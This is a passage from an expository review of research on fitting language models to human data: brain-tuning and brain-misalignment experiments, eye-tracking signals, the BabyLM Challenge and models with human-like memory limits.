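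In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) made models worse at predicting brain activity and tested what else the models got worse at. They used BERT, the small version of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. The brain data were the fMRI recordings from their earlier study, of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and recordings of people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme.

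Merlin and Toneva's method gives the model two outputs. One predicts words, as usual, and the other is a linear readout that predicts the brain scans from the model's internal activity. Training normally changes both a readout and the model beneath it to improve the readout's predictions. Merlin and Toneva inserted a "gradient reversal layer" between the two, which reverses the change to the model. The readout still gets better at finding information about the scans, while the model's activity comes to contain less of it. Training the model to predict words at the same time keeps it from losing its language ability.

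A control model went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva call this the "brain preserving" model, although its training does not reward brain fit. Any general harm from the extra training or the reversal should affect both models.

They then tested the models on Holmes, a benchmark with more than 200 probing datasets. The probes test for properties such as a word's part of speech, whether a sentence contains a negation, and whether a noun refers to something animate. They trained each probe six times from different random starting points, and counted a model as better on a dataset only if its advantage was statistically significant.

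Averaged over all models and recordings, the misaligned models won significantly less often than the controls. Merlin and Toneva also left out the reversal and trained "brain-tuned" models to predict the scans better. These beat the controls for all three models and both sets of recordings, but did not always beat the original models.

| Model | Brain recordings | Misaligned model significantly worse than control | Brain-tuned model significantly better than original |
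|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | *Harry Potter* | Yes | No |
| BERT | *Moth Radio Hour* | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | *Harry Potter* | No (*p* = 0.055) | No |
| GPT-2 | *Moth Radio Hour* | No | Yes |
| Llama | *Harry Potter* | Yes | Yes |
| Llama | *Moth Radio Hour* | Yes | Yes |

GPT-2's second failure isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the procedure caused little misalignment that could have had an effect. With the *Moth Radio Hour* recordings, it significantly lowered GPT-2's brain fit for only three participants. The other misaligned models tended to show the clearest losses in grammar and meaning, though the affected areas varied with the model and the recordings.

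Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence. There are several reasons to doubt that the experiment shows this much.

The analysis included a participant's data only if the misaligned model had significantly worse brain fit than the control and no significant difference in word prediction. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants qualified. The results therefore apply only to cases in which the manipulation worked, though excluding the others is reasonable. Some misaligned models may also have been slightly worse at predicting words, since a real difference can be too small to be statistically significant.

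The win rate measures how consistently one model beats another, but not by how much. If a probe scores nearly the same each time it is trained, a loss of half a point can count as much as a loss of twenty points.

A model may still use a property to predict words even if the property is harder for a probe to read. By design, the misaligned models predicted the held-out parts of the stories about as well as the controls did. A model can therefore lose much of its brain fit without getting detectably worse at its original task, which counts against a tight link between brain fit and task performance.

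Finally, the harm may come mostly from losing information about the text, rather than from anything specific to brain data. Real scans carry such information, including word meanings, and simple features of this kind accounted for most of GPT-2 XL's brain score in the reanalysis by Feghhi and colleagues. Training a model to hide whatever predicts the scans would remove some of that information, and probes that need it would do worse. Shuffled scans don't control for this, because they carry no usable information about the text. A better control would train a model to hide something else related to meaning, such as simple word vectors. If its probing scores fell just as much, the harm would not be specific to brain data.

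The comparisons with brain-tuned models have a similar problem. Only the controls went through gradient reversal, and it may have harmed them, which could explain part of the difference. The original models did not go through gradient reversal, but they also had no extra training on the stories. The brain-tuned models need to be compared with models trained the same way on shuffled scans, without the reversal.

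### Tuning on brain data to improve a model

Speech models take sound as input instead of text, and their brain scores rely heavily on simple features of sound, even in brain regions that respond to meaning. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tried to reduce this reliance in three models of about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of OpenAI's Whisper that encodes sound. They trained the models to predict the fMRI scans of eight people, each of whom had listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They tuned a separate model on each person's scans.

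Tuning raised the brain scores of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT by about 30% in language regions outside the auditory cortex. Tuned HuBERT scored almost as high as a version more than three times its size. Whisper's score did not rise significantly. To measure how much the scores relied on simple sound features, the researchers removed the part of each model's activity that those features could predict and checked how far the score fell. It fell less after tuning for all three models.

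Performance also improved on five of six tasks, including recognising speech and identifying spoken commands. On the sixth, recognising emotions, one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. Models tuned on shuffled scans generally did worse than the originals, and further training on the stories' audio made little difference. The gains therefore depended on matching the scans to the right sounds.

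But the gains did not depend on a higher brain score, since Whisper improved substantially on the tasks even though its brain score did not rise. The gains also did not require brain data. When Moussa and colleagues trained Wav2vec 2.0 to predict the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model, it did slightly better than the brain-tuned version on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. Speech models may lack information about meaning that text models already have, and brain scans may simply be a noisy source of it.

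Those two tasks are also odd tests of meaning. One is to identify which speech sounds occur in a recording, and the other is to say which of three groups a sentence belongs to in a dataset designed to cover the sounds and dialects of American English. Moussa and colleagues consider meaning helpful for both tasks because training on text models improved performance on them.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on three people's scans together. Brain scores rose by up to 50%, and they also improved for people and stories not in the training data. The tuned models did at least as well as the originals on the same two tasks. With enough scans, tuned Wav2vec 2.0 matched a version trained on Llama 2's activity.

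*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that tuning on fMRI also improved predictions of the much faster ECoG recordings. The better brain fit therefore does not seem to come only from peculiarities of fMRI, such as its slow signal.

Text models have less to gain, because they already learn a lot about meaning from text. Tuning can still help them predict brain responses. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* cites an earlier study in which training BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings improved its predictions of fMRI responses, even for people whose recordings weren't used in training. Some researchers also report better task performance. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) trained text models on scans of bilingual people reading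 stories in English and Chinese. In a presentation of this work, they reported gains on seven of the nine GLUE tasks for an English-only model and on eight for a multilingual one.

A count of improved tasks doesn't measure how large the gains were, and not every attempt has clearly helped. For example, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a LessWrong post, describes an inconclusive attempt to improve models' moral reasoning using fMRI data.

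These methods may also matter less for large models. Moussa and colleagues found that the gains on tasks shrank as the speech models got larger, although more brain data increased the gains. A few hours of scans can add only a limited amount to what a model has learned from trillions of words.

### Eye movements as a training signal

Eye movements are much cheaper to record than brain scans, and for about a decade engineers have used them to improve models. They usually want better performance, so they rarely check whether the model also becomes more human-like.

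One approach gives a model the order in which a reader looks at the words. For "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", this might be "girl, fed, lamb, remained, fed, lamb, remained, calm", where the jump from "remained" back to "fed" shows where the reader had trouble. Few datasets include real eye movements, so *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) generated synthetic ones with another model and added them to BERT.

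Eye movements seem to help mainly when a model has little other training data. With only 200 to 1,000 labelled examples per task, the new model's average score on GLUE was 2–4% higher than BERT's. With all the examples, it beat BERT on four of eight tasks, roughly matched it on three, and did notably worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical. The paper suggests that the order of the eye movements may have obscured the order of the words, which matters most for that task.

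More recent work uses eye movements in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers often use people's preferences to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on GazeReward, a 2025 method that gives the reward model predictions of where readers would look. The paper also cites a 2024 study that used real eye-tracking data as direct feedback in preference training. These methods use gaze to infer what people want from an answer, rather than to predict how long they take to read it.

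### How both results can hold

Kiegeland and colleagues found that models performed worse when they fit reading times better, while Merlin and Toneva found that performance and fit to brain activity worsened together. Both findings can be right because the experiments changed different things.

Surprisal and perplexity both depend on a model's output, so raising the surprisal of "Tupelo" to match readers makes perplexity worse. Brain scores depend on the model's internal activity, and many patterns of internal activity can lead to the same output. Training can therefore change a model's brain score while barely changing its word predictions, as it did in the misaligned models.

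Similarly, BLiMP scores depend on a model's output probabilities, whereas Holmes scores depend on its internal activity. Tuning could lower a model's BLiMP score and raise its Holmes score if it made grammatical information easier to read from the internal activity but distorted how that activity is converted into probabilities.

Some of the conflict may also come from damage done by the tuning itself. Kiegeland and colleagues compared tuned models with untuned ones, whereas Merlin and Toneva compared misaligned models with others given similar training. As an invented example, suppose GPT-2 scores 82% on BLiMP before tuning, 80% after tuning on real reading times and 78% after tuning on random ones. Human data would then look harmful compared with the original model but helpful compared with the control.

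The effect of tuning also depends on what else the model is trained to do at the same time. Merlin and Toneva kept training their models to predict words, while Kiegeland and colleagues used only the penalty to limit how much theirs changed, and left it out of the main experiment. Some of the harm in the reading-time experiment could therefore come from the method and not from the human data.

To test directly whether predicting text conflicts with predicting reading behavior, researchers could tune copies of one model on reading times, brain scans, or shuffled versions of either, while still training every copy to predict words. They would then evaluate all the copies on the same tasks, including some that people use language models for. If perplexity rose only in the copy tuned on real reading times, the conflict would be real. If it rose just as much in the copies tuned on shuffled data,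 the tuning itself would be the cause.

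## Models trained with human-like amounts of text and memory

Tuning on human data starts with a model already trained on far more text than anyone could read. Other researchers impose human limits from the start, by training models on about as much language as a child receives or building them to lose information about earlier words. If models differ from readers because they are trained on too much text and retain too much of the preceding context, either limit should make them more human-like.

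### How much language a child receives

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, according to research cited by Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are 150,000 times the rounded figure and 625,000 times what a child at the bottom of the range hears by age 12. Both factors would be somewhat lower in words, since many tokens are only pieces of words.

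The budget is large for a test of how children learn grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. At 2 to 7 million words a year, they would have heard only 10 to 35 million. A model that needs 100 million words to learn a grammatical rule has therefore had at least twice as many words as those children.

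### The argument for human-scale models

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, argue that psychologists need models trained on human amounts of language. Their main argument concerns what children could learn without innate grammatical knowledge:

1. If a network with no built-in grammar learns a rule, the rule can be learned without built-in grammar.
2. This is informative about children only if the network had no crucial advantage that children lack.
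3. A network that reads thousands of times more sentences than a child may find evidence that no child encounters.
4. The network should therefore see no more examples of the construction in question than a child typically hears.

The kind of text matters too. About 17% of Llama 3's training text was computer code, and text from the web may include linguistics articles that discuss the same sentences researchers use as tests. Researchers can search a corpus of 100 million words for such material, or remove a construction from it and retrain the model. They can hardly do either with a corpus of trillions of words, which companies often keep secret.

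Wilcox and colleagues also cite the largest models' poorer fit to reading times. This is weaker support for training on a human-sized amount of text, because the fit peaked at about 20 times the number of words a child hears. It is a reason to avoid training on trillions of words, but not a reason to choose 100 million in particular.

### The BabyLM Challenge

In 2023, the same researchers put their argument into practice with the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best model on a fixed number of English words. One track allowed 100 million words, another allowed 10 million, and a third allowed 100 million plus other material, such as images or music. The organisers supplied a corpus that was about 56% transcribed or scripted speech, much of it film subtitles. Only about 5% was speech addressed to children, because fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it were available.

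Half of the overall score came from minimal pairs, mostly from BLiMP. Another 30% came from GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, for which teams fine-tuned their models. The remaining 20% came from MSGS, which tests whether a model tends to learn grammatical rules or superficial ones. In one of its tasks, a model learns to label "The big dog barked" as 1 and "A dog barked" as 0. The model could be detecting either the adjective or the word "the", so it is tested on sentences like "A big dog barked". Scores run from −1, for a model that always follows the superficial rule, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical rule.

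The organisers received 162 models. ELC-BERT, a modified version of BERT, won both text-only tracks.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE and SuperGLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT, retrained with 20 passes | 100 million words | 83 | 75 | 0.25 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | 0.29 |
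| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75 | 70 | 0.13 |

ELC-BERT's overall score was higher than Llama 2's. The comparison somewhat favoured the small models, because the organisers removed test items containing words that were rare in the 10-million-word corpus, and Llama 2 did the GLUE tasks from examples in its input, without fine-tuning. Wilcox and colleagues report that the small models often write repetitive or nonsensical text and follow instructions poorly. The results show that a network can learn much of the grammar in BLiMP from a human-like amount of text, but they do not show that it can do everything a large model does.

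ELC-BERT also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, processing at least 45 billion words counting repeats, and through the smaller corpus more than 2,000 times. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained the model with 20 passes, its BLiMP score fell by only two points, but it was no longer clearly better than its competitors, and its preference for grammatical rules fell by almost half. Wilcox and colleagues defend some repetition, arguing that people replay memories, but hundreds of complete passes are very different from what a child experiences.

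Thirteen of the 31 teams tried curriculum learning, in which a model starts with easy text and moves on to harder text, as a child might, but it seldom helped. The most successful changes were to the network's design and to how teams prepared the text, and few of these were motivated by psychology.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the organisers released improved text and a collection of images with text for the second round. Child-directed speech now made up about 29% of the main corpus. The winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. It scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Its developers could choose their own training text, and Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 19% of it was transcribed speech.

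*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round. The organisers now allowed at most ten passes through the text and added a track in which models could learn from a larger model's feedback. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth round. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition for Chinese.

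### Whether the best entries were also the most human-like

In the first round, Warstadt and colleagues gave an award to a study by Steuer and colleagues, which found early evidence that models with better benchmark scores were no better at predicting human language-processing data.

In 2025 the organisers began to score human-likeness separately and award prizes for it. Among other things, the new tests measured how well a model's surprisal correlates with reading times and whether the model learns words in the order children do. They also measured whether it inflects invented words as people do, for example when choosing between "veeded", "ved" and "vode" as the past tense of "veed". The table shows the winners of the two text-only tracks and some models for comparison.

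| Model | Training text | Human-likeness | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS-IT (human-likeness winner) | 100 million words | 20.4 | 52.9 |
| Simple Diffusion (task winner) | 100 million words | 12.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 100 million words | 17.1 | 55.4 |
| MoEP (human-likeness winner) | 10 million words | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (task winner) | 10 million words | 8.4 | 58.3 |
| AMLM-Hard | 10 million words | 26.7 | 58.0 |
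| GPT-2 (baseline) | 10 million words | 19.8 | 49.1 |

Both task winners were less human-like than an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same number of words. But the two AMLM models had nearly the same task score and very different human-likeness, so a model can do well on tasks without being unlike people. Charpentier and colleagues report that task and human-likeness scores rose together in every track except the one with 10 million words. For the 11 models they list in each text-only track, the correlation works out to about 0.5 with 100 million words and −0.4 with 10 million. With so few models, several of them versions of GPT-BERT, either figure could be due to chance.

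The GPT-BERT baselines allow a cleaner comparison. The organisers trained six and scored each one in two modes, so any difference between the modes must come from how the trained network was used. The fill-in-the-blank mode can use the words on both sides of the blank, while the left-to-right mode has only the earlier words, like a person reading a sentence for the first time. Switching to left-to-right prediction lowered the task score of all six and raised the human-likeness of five. For one model, human-likeness rose from 9.5 to 18.9 while the task score fell from 57.3 to 54.0.

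Charpentier and colleagues conclude that the methods that worked best also produce better cognitive models, but their results give this only limited support. Among models trained on 100 million words, one of the organisers' GPT-BERT baselines beat every new model they list on both scores.

### Models that forget

Training a Transformer on less text doesn't limit its memory for the current text, so some researchers have restricted how much of the context a model can use. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites a 2022 study in which models fit reading times better when given only a few recent words. Restricting context usually makes a model worse at predicting text, because it removes useful information, and it doesn't always improve the fit to reading times. Among the n-gram models tested in 2018, those that used fewer words of context were worse at predicting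 both text and reading times.

A gentler approach gives recent words more weight. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, describe two earlier studies of this approach. In 2024, De Varda and Marelli added a preference for recent words to an already trained GPT-2, and its fit to reading times improved. However, they had chosen the strength of the preference that gave the best fit, and it was very weak. In 2025, Clark and colleagues trained models with the same kind of preference and found no measurable gain. The fit did improve with ALiBi, which penalises words in proportion to their distance, more strongly in some attention heads than in others.

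Thamma and Heilbron got the opposite result. They trained small GPT-2-style models on the BabyLM corpus and multiplied the attention to each earlier token by a retention value:

retention(*d*) = 1 if *d* < *E*, and otherwise 1 − ((*d* − *E* + 1) / (*n* − *E*))^(1/(*e*α))

Here *d* is the distance back in tokens, *n* is the length of the context window, *e* is Euler's number (about 2.718) and α sets how fast memory fades. *E* is the size of a buffer of recent tokens that keep their full weight, much as people briefly retain the last few words they heard. In the main experiments, *E* was 10 and α was 2. In a 256-token window, a token five places back would keep its full weight, one 10 places back 64%, one 20 places back 44% and one 100 places back 17%.

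The experiment used ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same random starting point and saw the text in the same order, but only one forgot. The table shows the average effect of forgetting.

| Measure | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.3% lower | 2.0% lower |
| BLiMP accuracy | 1.0 points higher | 2.3 points higher |
| Fit to Natural Stories (total log-likelihood) | 176 lower | 98 lower |
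| Fit to Dundee (total log-likelihood) | 17 lower | 18 lower |

Forgetting made the models slightly better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times. Without the buffer, forgetting made text prediction worse too. The gain probably occurred because most grammatical relations in English are between nearby words, so a model that favours nearby words from the start doesn't have to learn this from a small corpus. Thamma and Heilbron expect the advantage to shrink when models train on billions of words and can learn the pattern from the data.

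The loss of fit is harder to explain. These models had far too little text to become superhuman, and those trained on 100 million words still fitted reading times better than those trained on 10 million. Fit worsened most on rare words, which would be expected if the models had memorised too much. But memorising too much should also make the predicted reading times for those words too short, and there was no sign of this.

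The result shows that giving a model a human-like limitation can make its output less human-like, but human memory limits may still be relevant to reading. In this experiment, forgetting depended only on distance, whereas people may keep an important name and lose the words around it. A 2022 model by Hahn and colleagues retains words selectively, and it predicts human difficulty with nested clauses better than a model with perfect memory does. To find out why the studies disagree, researchers could train otherwise identical models with each kind of forgetting and test them on the same reading times.

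### Sight, action and conversation

Children learn from more than words. They can find out that bananas are yellow by looking at one, so a word count understates the evidence available to them. Models have the advantage that their text is already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound.

Attempts to train models on more than text have had little success so far. In 2023, entries that used images, audio or music did not reliably score higher. In 2025, only one team entered the track for images and text. Its model scored 49.0 on language tasks, compared with 55.8 for the organisers' best baseline in that track and 63.0 for their best text-only baseline. This is weak evidence that images don't help, because the organisers supplied them only after another network had processed them. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held models back.

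Conversation is also hard to imitate. In the winning entry of the 2025 feedback track, the model continued a story and a much larger Llama model graded the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Models in this track generally scored lower than those trained on 100 million words of ordinary text. The Llama model was also trained on far more text than any parent has encountered, so even a successful result would have been hard to compare with a child's experience. One award-winning study that year found that models trained on 100 million words fall well short of children at pragmatics.

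Researchers could measure what sight contributes by training two models on the same words and also showing one model what a child saw as each word was spoken. If that model learned the same grammar from fewer words, sight would account for part of the gap between how many words children and models need. Recordings from children's point of view exist, but they cover a tiny fraction of what one child experiences.

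### Whether small models lack capacity

A model trained on little text may also fail because it is too small. The BabyLM rules limit the number of training words but not the number of parameters. Most teams still build small models, because a large network can memorise a small corpus instead of learning general patterns. In 2023, some teams did better with larger models, while others did well with very small ones.

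Charpentier and colleagues found that their models could not reliably learn a task from examples in the input. This failure may depend partly on training settings, and it is poor evidence that a human amount of language is too little. The ability may need more training, and Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the induction heads it requires appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But in experiments by Aoyama and Wilcox, some small models went through the corresponding change at around 64 million tokens when each training step used less text.

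Researchers can test whether a model fails on a construction because it has too few parameters by training models of different sizes on the same text, adjusting the training settings for each size. If models of every size failed, lack of capacity would be an unlikely explanation.

### Whether a human-sized corpus makes a human learner

Bazin and colleagues accept that small models learn some grammar but deny that these models learn it as children do. The best models still score below the individual human average of nearly 90% on BLiMP. Taking the majority answer of the 20 people tested raises the human score to 96%.

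The gap is wider on constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs for such constructions. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on up to 50 million words didn't help. Wilcox and colleagues had found that BabyLM entries did as well on the parts of BLiMP that test these constructions as on the rest. The two studies used different models and test sentences, and running the strongest BabyLM entries on PoSH-Bench would show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

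Bazin and colleagues also use the kind of training text to argue that GPT-2 does not learn like a child. If it did, they say, child-directed speech should affect how well it learns. But GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child-directed speech or Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP. The premise that child-directed speech should matter is disputed. Among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming, adults rarely speak directly to young children, yet the children learn the language. Another study found that GPT-2 did learn more from child-oriented text than from Wikipedia.

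Comparing how models and children develop would show more directly whether models learn like children than comparing their final scores would. Since 2025, BabyLM teams have had to submit copies of their models from many points in training. On average, these models got no better at forming the past tense of invented verbs for the first 10 to 50 million words, and then improved. Fifty million words is more than a child hears by the age of seven, and English-speaking children add "-ed" to unfamiliar verbs well before then. A model that learned like a child would acquire such abilities after similar amounts of language, in a similar order, and with similar mistakes.
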